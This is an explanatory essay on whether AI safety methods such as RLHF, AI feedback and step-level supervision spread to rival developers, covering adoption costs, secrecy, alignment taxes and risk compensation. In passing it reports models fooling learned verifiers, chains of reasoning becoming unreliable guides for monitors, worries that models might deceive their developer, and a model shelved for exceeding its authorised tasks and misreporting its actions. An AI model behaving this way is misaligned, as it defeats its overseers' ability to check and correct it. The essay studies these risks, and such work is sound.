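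*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, addresses RLHF's need for people to label harmful answers. The model answers a troubling request, criticises its answer against a short list of written principles, and rewrites it. It then learns from the rewritten answers. Next, an AI uses the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and a reward model learns from those choices. People still supply the judgments about helpfulness.

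Anthropic wanted to study how AI could help supervise other AI, and to make the principles behind a model's behaviour easier to inspect. It also wanted fewer evasive refusals, and a way to change a model's objective without collecting new human labels each time. Any company would want the last two, whatever it thought about safety.

AI feedback has spread well beyond its original purpose. *Dyve* (2025), for example, trains a model to find mistakes in step-by-step reasoning. It used DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose language model, to confirm where each error began, and collected about 117,000 examples without a person checking every step. Training for accurate reasoning did not require a constitution. Ngo believes AI now helps Anthropic with so much of the work of checking its models that the company can no longer reliably tell whether they are deceiving it.

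When only the final answer is checked, a model that reaches the right answer through a lucky mistake earns the same reward as one that reasons correctly. Step-by-step supervision, also called process supervision, was developed to address this weakness. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions to maths problems, then trained a verifier to predict the marks. The verifier scores a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step is correct. Ten steps at 99 percent each give a score of 90 percent, but if one of them falls to 20 percent, the score drops to 18 percent.

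OpenAI saw a safety benefit in rewarding a model for reasoning that people have approved, and described the result as a negative alignment tax. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over checking only final answers at about 8 percent, and notes that the labelling took a lot of paid work. A later theoretical paper, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), tries to explain when step-level labels help, and describes the question as still open three years after the experiment.

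Other developers have adopted the idea in altered forms. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites the OpenAI result in support of a program that checks the arithmetic and sources behind answers to financial questions. But step-level supervision has been less successful than expected for training the largest reasoning models. DeepSeek tried it while developing R1 and gave it up, partly because the model could learn to fool the verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism of learned verifiers and proposes that a program run fixed checks on each step. It also describes work on agents, where developers estimate an action's value from the outcome of the task because nobody can be certain whether a single action was correct. Some researchers now train verifiers with formal proof tools instead of human labels. Developers still check steps, but often without the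 human approval that was central to the safety argument.

### A layer on top of the architecture

RLHF, AI feedback and step-by-step supervision are training methods, and scaling makes an existing design larger. None of them is an architecture derived from a formal theory of safety. Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3's architecture for every model they trained. The preference formula behind RLHF comes from a 1952 statistical model, and engineers learned by experiment how well it worked for language.

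The history supports one part of the institute's claim. Safety researchers produced something that other AI builders wanted and adopted out of self-interest, with no treaty or regulation requiring it. But adoption was easy because the builders didn't have to change the foundations of their existing models. A company with a half-finished language model could add RLHF for a small fraction of what it had already spent. The industry's most widely adopted safety method is therefore a version of the "strap-on safety" that the institute's staff had dismissed.

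The institute also misjudged which part of the research its rivals would want. Its staff expected other developers to benefit from basic decisions about how an AI should reason. Those developers worked out the reasoning themselves by training ever larger networks, but then lacked a practical way to tell the networks what people wanted. This was a modest, everyday form of the problem of human values, and there was a large market for solutions to it.

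A defender of the institute could reply that RLHF was never a safety method in the relevant sense. It trains a model to give answers that people approve of, which doesn't guarantee how a far more capable system would behave when nobody could judge its work. A defender who argues this can keep the premise that safety cannot be added afterwards, but can no longer cite RLHF as an example of rivals adopting a safe design.

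## Whether rivals can and will take up a new design

A safe design will spread through self-interest only if other developers can learn how it works and want to build with it. AI developers are good at learning from one another, although the leading companies now publish less than they used to. The bigger obstacle is that developers have reasons to hesitate before replacing an architecture that already works.

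### How design ideas spread

The spread of a design idea is easiest to trace through published papers. H3's designers used Anthropic's study of induction heads within a year of its publication. Nvidia's Nemotron 3, a family of large commercial models descended from H3 through Mamba, began to appear about three years after H3.

Developers can also download and study open-weight models. The developer of such a model releases its weights, the numerical values that training produced. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) distinguishes this from full open source, where the developer also releases the training data and code. A rival who downloads the weights also learns the architecture, because nobody can run the weights without it. But the rival does not learn how the developer prepared the data or which other designs failed.

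People who change jobs can take that knowledge with them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) called the movement of staff and interns an important way for ideas to spread. RLHF reached DeepMind's chatbot partly this way. Bostrom also pointed out that copying takes time and effort even when nothing is secret, so whoever has an idea first has a short monopoly on it. Companies do original research partly to keep the skills they need to use other people's results.

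A developer can also imitate a rival's product without knowing how it works. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that Chinese companies made much of their recent progress this way, though several of the companies deny it. Distillation copies a model's behaviour, so the imitator can have a completely different architecture. Rivals could therefore copy the abilities of models built on a safe design while the design itself stays secret.

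### What the gap in performance measures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long open-weight models take to match the best commercial models available to the public. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

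Most other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can train for a public test, even by accident. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if American companies succeed in blocking distillation.

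These figures suggest that followers keep fairly close to the leaders, but they only roughly show how fast ideas spread, because performance also depends on chips and data. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, a shortage that knowing a rival's design would not have fixed. Distillation, by contrast, can close a performance gap without the follower learning anything about the leader's design.

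Companies may also keep their best models to themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its lead is probably longer than a comparison of public models suggests, as Raschka acknowledges. Ideas can also pass from followers to leaders. If a leading company adopted a good architecture from a weaker open model, the idea would have spread, but the performance gap would widen.

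### Why companies now publish less

In 2017 Bostrom wrote that AI researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. It was in the companies' interest to allow this, because talented young researchers wanted to build a reputation and preferred employers who let them publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer publish the architectures of their best models. Companies have also begun to hide their models' detailed reasoning, which gives imitators less to learn from. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation.

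An outside review of Anthropic shows how far this secrecy extends. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this, and it attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI.

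Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

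MIRI had a safety argument but no profit motive when it stopped disclosing its research in 2018. A company that discovered an architectural advantage today would have both reasons to hide it, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more. Rivals would have to rediscover the design or hire someone who knew it.

### What it costs to switch

In 2013 Fox understood the institute to believe that rivals would have to scrap their projects to adopt a safe design. A staff member who replied under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* saw some truth in this, citing Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. The staff member thought outreach would probably not yet work on even 10 percent of the most intelligent AI researchers.

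Fox's summary fitted projects like OpenCog, whose programmers would have lost years of work on a large, hand-written system. Companies that train networks replace their models often, so the loss of any one model matters less to them. Their lasting investments are in chips, software, staff skills and evidence that a design keeps improving as it gets bigger. An added training stage, such as RLHF, preserves nearly all of this:

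| Investment | Added training stage | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The company uses the ones it has | The design may run slowly on them |
| Software | Engineers write some extra training code | Engineers may have to rewrite the code that trains and runs the model |
| Staff skills | Most people's work stays the same | Staff have to relearn what makes training succeed |
| Proven scaling | The company can test the stage on a finished model | The company cannot be sure until it trains a very large model |

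A new architecture can require new software, and few companies would do that much work for a modest improvement in design. H3's designers, for example, had to write new software for graphics chips. DeepSeek faces a similar job even without a new architecture, because it is moving its code from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, to CANN, Huawei's open-source one. It wants to depend less on foreign chips while the United States restricts access to them.

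How well a new design will scale is the hardest of these factors to predict. Developers have years of evidence about how much a transformer improves with more data and computation. A new design may do well in small tests and then disappoint, as H3 did on a larger recall task.

An invented example shows how a company could sensibly refuse a better design. Suppose it expects to spend $1 billion on training its next model. A new architecture is safer and would cut the training bill to $800 million, but the company would have to spend $100 million on software and trials first. There is also a 15 percent chance that the new model will fail at full size, in which case the company must pay for the old design as well. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

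- old design: 1,000
- new design: 100 + 800 + (0.15 × 1,000) = 1,050

The company keeps the old design, although the new one is safer and 20 percent cheaper to train. It would switch if it valued the extra safety at more than $50 million, or if it planned to train a second model of the same kind, because it would then expect to save another $170 million. But the calculation leaves out delay. If the switch took six months and rivals released better models in the meantime, the lost sales could easily exceed these savings.

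The company would also switch if a rival had already shown that the design worked at full size, because the risk of failure would disappear and the expected cost would fall to $900 million. Every company therefore has a reason to wait for another to try the design first, and a good design could go unused for years. A government or a group of donors could end the wait by paying for one large trial and publishing the result.

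Adding a training stage is much less risky than adopting a new design. RLHF took about 1.6 percent as much computation as GPT-3's original training. At that rate, a new stage would add $16 million to the cost of a $1 billion model. Companies now spend a larger share on later stages of training, but if a new stage failed, they would still have the model they started with.

Hybrid models show that companies will change an architecture if they can do so in steps. Their developers kept some attention layers and still trained the networks by gradient descent. A design from a formal safety theory might not allow this. If Yudkowsky was right to doubt that developers could fit a safe architecture to an existing system, a rival would have to adopt the whole design at once and bear the full cost of switching.

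### Why sharing safety ideas is different

Bostrom argued that openness about algorithms and source code would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only data and computing power separate them, and more of them stay near the front. The leader then can't be as cautious without risking its lead. Suppose a company needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system works. If its lead is shorter than that, a less careful developer may overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe version.

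Going by Raschka's figures, if the company with the best public model stopped for six months and had nothing better in reserve, an open-weight model three months behind would probably overtake it halfway through the pause. Other companies with closed models might do so sooner.

Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. Developers can fairly easily share a warning about a newly discovered fault or a test for dangerous behaviour without revealing too much. They cannot do this with a safe architecture that also makes AI cheaper or more capable, because publishing the safety idea also publishes the capability idea. A closer race would matter much less if the design made every AI safe, but publishing a partial solution would leave developers with less time and money for the precautions they still needed.

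Wide adoption of a safe design would remove whatever dangers its theory covered, but it would also spread any mistake in the theory to every rival's systems. Bostrom warned that developers who work from the same code may build many AIs with the same flaw.

He also gave a reason to let outsiders examine safety work in particular. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about whether it is capable, because they soon see what a capable system can do. Independent critics are therefore likely to improve safety research more than capabilities research. A developer can get this criticism without publishing the design by giving the critics private access.

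### What companies share in 2026

Companies have begun to give outsiders this kind of access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version (METR, 2026).

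The reviewers do not always agree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential material from the review, and METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

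Such reviews give the public some check on what companies say about their models. They do little to spread a safer design, because only the company and the reviewer see the technical details, while rivals see mainly the conclusions. A developer that wanted rivals to build more safely would have to release its method and accept that they might use it to compete.

Competition makes that hard and discourages companies from slowing down alone. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry, in a published essay, to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

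Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued all four companies. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs allege the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Their lead lawyer also argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies determine how safe it is.

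Amodei foresaw the legal problem. His essay asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Without a waiver, companies may avoid even useful technical discussions because their lawyers cannot be sure which ones a court would allow.

The plaintiffs' complaint concerns an agreement to slow down, not the publication of a safety method. If a safe design had a negative alignment tax, each company could profit from adopting it without an agreement. If the design cost more or performed worse, each company would want its rivals to promise to accept the same disadvantage. Such a promise would be much closer to what the plaintiffs want the court to forbid.

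## Whether the safety comes along with the borrowed idea

A company that borrows a safety method to improve its product has no commercial reason to keep the parts that don't improve it. Self-interest is therefore less likely to spread safety when developers can easily separate what makes a method safe from what makes it useful. They can do this easily with training from human feedback, because whoever collects the feedback decides what to reward.

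### Helpfulness without harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, contractors asked a model for help with ordinary writing tasks and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to get the model to misbehave, for example to help plan a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful reply so that training could discourage such replies. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were far easier to talk into harmful answers than models trained on both data sets.

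Anthropic used helpful-only models for research. *Constitutional AI* started with them and then trained them to be harmless too. A less careful company could skip the harmlessness training and sell the helpful-only model. It would have copied RLHF exactly, except for one data set. Herd had this stripped-down version in mind when objecting to the term "negative alignment tax".

The company might even prefer to drop the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, so it tended to give the higher score to the reply that the other group of contractors had rejected. The easiest way to be harmless is to refuse, which doesn't help with a task. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Larger reward models trained on both data sets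 handled the conflict much better, but a company that trains only on the helpfulness data avoids it altogether.

There is some evidence that safety and ability are separate inside the network too. In an experiment described in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), researchers switched off the neurons that mattered most for reasoning in two models. The models got much worse at a reasoning task but hardly any worse at a safety task. However, the safety task was much easier to begin with, and performance on an easy task is more likely to survive damage to the network. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says that some refusal behaviour is modular, because researchers have located components responsible for it in particular models, but it does not conclude that safety as a whole is a filter attached to the network.

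### What it costs to keep the safety

A developer who borrows an idea is more likely to keep its safety if doing so doesn't make the system worse. Bai and colleagues compared models' average scores on seven standard tests before and after RLHF, using models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when answering without worked examples and scored about the same with them. Anthropic put the dividing line at roughly 10 billion parameters and called the gain an "alignment bonus".

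The bonus is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bai and colleagues compared the trained models with raw ones, so the gain could have come entirely from the helpfulness data. They also noted that they had collected their feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made it suit large models better than small ones.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the abilities a 3-billion-parameter language model lost during training. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a separate reward model picked the best, and the language model learned from it. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily declined, while its common sense improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues tried half a dozen remedies, all of which recovered some of the lost ability but lowered the reward. The best was to average the model's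 weights from before and after RLHF. A developer who borrows RLHF can easily shift this average towards the old model, which restores abilities but removes some of the alignment.

The tax varies from model to model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives results for two open models of similar size at a low and a high strength of alignment. At the higher strength, the Llama model's score on school maths problems fell from 57.0 to 54.7 percent, while the Qwen model's fell from 82.2 to 65.5 percent. Truthfulness rose by 7 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen. The paper describes the loss of reasoning as slight, which fits Llama's result but not Qwen's.

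Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have raised the question again. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, going through the set five times. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and the other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. The table gives the model's average score on three maths and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

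| Stage of training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more ability than it had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain reduced harmful answers much less, and the model lost much less ability. Each version took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the main drawback was the lost ability rather than the computing time. The figures are rough because one of the three tests has only 30 problems, and Huang and colleagues count a request for a Spanish swear word as a harmful question.

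Later work suggests that much of the trade-off came from the data, though Huang and colleagues thought it seemed unavoidable with this sequence of training. DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop thinking after a sentence or so, and the model then, unsurprisingly, does badly at maths. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite safety examples to resemble the model's own style of reasoning. Training on the rewritten examples raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent compared with ordinary training on DirectRefusal, without making the model less safe.

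*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a method that removes the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training, in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The method checks each training step for conflict between safety and reasoning. If a safety update would move the network's settings three units in a direction that does not affect reasoning and one unit in a direction that makes reasoning worse, the method keeps the first movement and cancels the second. This guarantee is approximate and works best for small steps, so Sun and colleagues train the model on maths and coding problems at the same time.

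With this method, a developer who wants a safe model no longer has to give up ability to get one. The method is much less persuasive to a developer who doesn't care about safety. It separates safety updates from reasoning updates, so a company could leave out the safety updates and keep all of the reasoning.

### How a borrower can lose safety by accident

Developers can also make a model less safe without meaning to. The model in Huang and colleagues' experiment gave more than three times as many harmful answers after reasoning training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, concludes that distillation and later training may systematically weaken safety. A rival that imitates a safe model's answers to useful questions may never see how that model handles dangerous ones.

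*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could prevent such losses. The researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which a user sometimes proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right, so the model always agreed. Its arithmetic improved, even on a related kind of problem that was not in the training data. But it also began to confirm answers that it could otherwise recognise as wrong, in other areas of maths and even on capital cities and medicine.

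In the other experiment, a model learned to give harmful medical advice, and the aim was to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. The harmful advice stood in for skills that are useful in one job and dangerous elsewhere. A model that manages workers, for example, might need to be a little assertive about power.

Azarbal and colleagues compared seven ways of protecting the model's good behaviour using a set of alignment examples less than a quarter the size of the main training data. Simply mixing the examples into that data did not work, because the model learned the examples but generalised little from them. Giving them enough weight to prevent the damage made the model worse at its task. Penalising the model for departing from its original answers on the alignment examples worked better than most of the more complex methods. In the arithmetic experiment, the best result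 came from cancelling the part of each update that conflicted with alignment, much as Sun and colleagues later did to protect reasoning. No method completely removed the trade-off between alignment and task performance.

Only six training runs support each arithmetic result, and the runs varied a lot. The training data also had flaws that a careful person could have spotted in advance. Flaws that nobody notices could be harder to deal with. A rival that adds its own data to a borrowed model would therefore have to test the model's behaviour well outside the subject of that data, and repeat those tests as it changed the model.

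### When a safety score measures ability

A developer that borrows the idea may also believe it has kept the safety when it has only made its model more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety tests track general ability. They combined 12 ability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, and this score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results on those tests. They then checked whether the models that ranked highest for ability also ranked highest for safety.

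With n models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent.

For MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's replies match human preferences, the measured correlation with ability was 78.7 percent. For Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous replies, it was 62.1 percent. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so these "alignment" tests behaved much like ordinary ability tests. The amount of computation used to train a model predicted the two scores about equally well. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 percent as low, but warned that a low correlation doesn't make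 a test good.

People prefer clever answers, so a model can climb these rankings without becoming any less willing to cause harm. Safety researchers worry about that willingness, so the same numbers don't establish the optimistic reading that safety improves with ability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as progress in safety. The study compared finished models rather than models with and without a given method, so it does not show that every safety method is just a way of improving ability. But it does show why a rising alignment score is poor evidence that a developer who borrows an idea has kept the part that makes it safe.

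### Usefulness that depends on safety

Safety would spread reliably if a design stopped working well without it. The programming language Rust comes close to this in ordinary software, but no method measured so far gives an AI developer a comparable reason to keep harmlessness. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that safer designs will perform somewhat worse in many cases, but says some design choices might improve both safety and performance.

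Visible reasoning was a promising candidate for a safety benefit that spreads with a useful idea. Models solve harder problems when they write out their steps, and people can read those steps for signs of trouble, so rivals who wanted the ability adopted the safety benefit too. But the ability does not depend on the text being an accurate or complete record of how the model reached its answer. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, draws partly on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems could become harder to audit and monitor. In December 2026 the institute reported that visible reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Developers can keep the improved ability even as the safety benefit fades.

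Reasoning might also make models safer by helping them recognise malicious requests. The three safest models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* were all reasoning models. But their developers may also have trained them more carefully for safety, and Huang and colleagues' model became more dangerous when it learned to reason. Reasoning seems to make a model safer if the developer trains the model to use it for safety, and otherwise to improve only its maths.

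Customers provide a more dependable link, because they are unlikely to buy a driverless car that is fast but crashes. They also want an AI agent to do what they asked and report truthfully what it did. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (NDTV Profit) reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

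The decision suggests that a developer can lose a product because of poor alignment, which gives rivals a selfish reason to borrow some kinds of safety. This is only one case, and OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard than customers would have. The incentive also covers only faults that customers or testers can see. A company has less to gain commercially from preventing a rare disaster, especially one that would mostly harm people who aren't its customers.

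### Spending a safety advance on capability

Rivals that borrow the safe part and use it properly may still end up as dangerous as before, because a safer method lets them take risks that they previously avoided. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) provides a formal model of this problem as an interactive tool. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls the effect "risk compensation" and compares it with cyclists who ride less carefully because they wear helmets. Helmets usually still help overall, but AI companies also have to worry that a rival will use the extra safety to get ahead.

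A related model, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), gives a developer's safety as

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here X is what the developer spends on safety, p is the AI's performance, and A is how effectively the developer turns spending into safety. The exponent α determines how much extra spending helps, and θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety, so a breakthrough that doubles A lets the developer double performance and stay as safe as before without spending more on safety.

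A simplified example shows why a developer might choose to do this. Two companies compete for a prize. If one builds an AI with performance p and the other with performance q, the first wins with probability p / (p + q). The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability k × p, in which case nobody gets anything. The first company therefore maximises

p / (p + q) × (1 − k × p)

More performance improves a company's chance of winning but makes the prize less likely to survive. If x is the risk the company takes and y is its rival's, the formula becomes x × (1 − x) / (x + y), which no longer contains k, the danger per unit of performance. When each company responds optimally to the other, both accept a risk of one third, whatever k is. A safety advance that halves k therefore leads both companies to double performance, and the risk stays the same.

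This changes if technology limits performance. In the last two columns of the table, the limit is 50 units. The cautious companies follow the formula, while the reckless ones want only to win and always build the most powerful AI they can.

| Danger per unit of performance | Risk: cautious, no limit | Risk: cautious, limit of 50 | Risk: reckless, limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
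| 0.8% | 33% | 33% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25% | 33% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The first advance, from 1 to 0.8 percent, does not reduce the risk from cautious companies, because they use all of it to improve performance. Larger advances help once these companies reach the limit. Reckless companies are already at the limit, so every advance makes them safer. Modeling Cooperation also concludes that safety research may do the most good when companies care least about safety.

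An architectural advantage would also raise the limit. If a new design cut the danger from 1 to 0.5 percent but raised the limit from 50 to 60, the cautious companies' risk would be 30 percent instead of 25. A design that made AI cheaper to build might also bring in a third company. With three competitors and no limit, each would accept a risk of 40 percent, so the safer design would have increased the overall danger.

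These results depend on their assumptions. The example assumes that an advance reduces danger by the same proportion at every level of performance, which would be unusual. In Trager and colleagues' model, a safety advance can increase total risk only under restrictive conditions, and Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. It is much more plausible that greater risk-taking would offset only part of the safety gain.

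Other models suggest different ways a shared advance could backfire. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can go on racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind sometimes holds back a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A borrowed design that helped it catch up could therefore also prompt it to take the risk.

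People in a laboratory game behaved somewhat as these models suggest. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's last move. The game was much simpler than running an AI company, but the result supports the idea that competition can change how much risk people take even if their attitude to risk stays the same.

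Borrowing a design could also lead a developer to take more precautions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable developer in a hurry, who weighs safety against usefulness. If each further gain in usefulness is worth less than the last, a more capable AI lets this developer give up more usefulness for safety. A developer that saved money by borrowing a design could likewise spend it on precautions. But this requires the developer to value safety for its own sake, and the self-interest argument was meant to work without that assumption.

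### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a more radical objection in *AI Safety*, that partial safety may be worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

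1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

Suppose AI gains one unit of power a year and has a 50 percent chance of failing in any year. On average, the first failure comes in the second year. If safety measures reduce the chance to 10 percent, the first failure comes in the tenth year on average, from a system five times as powerful. A borrowed safety method could have this effect across a whole industry at once.

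One reply is that safety may improve fast enough to prevent the failure, since a risk that keeps falling can stay small in total, as with the billion self-modifications. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety gets progressively harder to achieve. They add that even if safety kept pace on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and one lapse would be enough to cause the failure. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will achieve perfect safety, but they do not make failure certain.

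Another reply is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but 2,000 more people survive. They accept that such cases are complicated, because an early disaster might frighten people into preventing later ones, and AI that seems safe may attract more money and so reach a dangerous level sooner.

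A third group of critics would concentrate on limiting the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with more powerful systems, but they make an exception for safety measures that also help during a failure, which matters for borrowed designs. If the climber gets handles fixed to the rock instead of chalk, she will climb higher, but she can also grab them as she falls. RLHF is mostly like the chalk, because it made language models pleasant enough for companies to sell and for people to trust with more work, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop a model that has already gone wrong.
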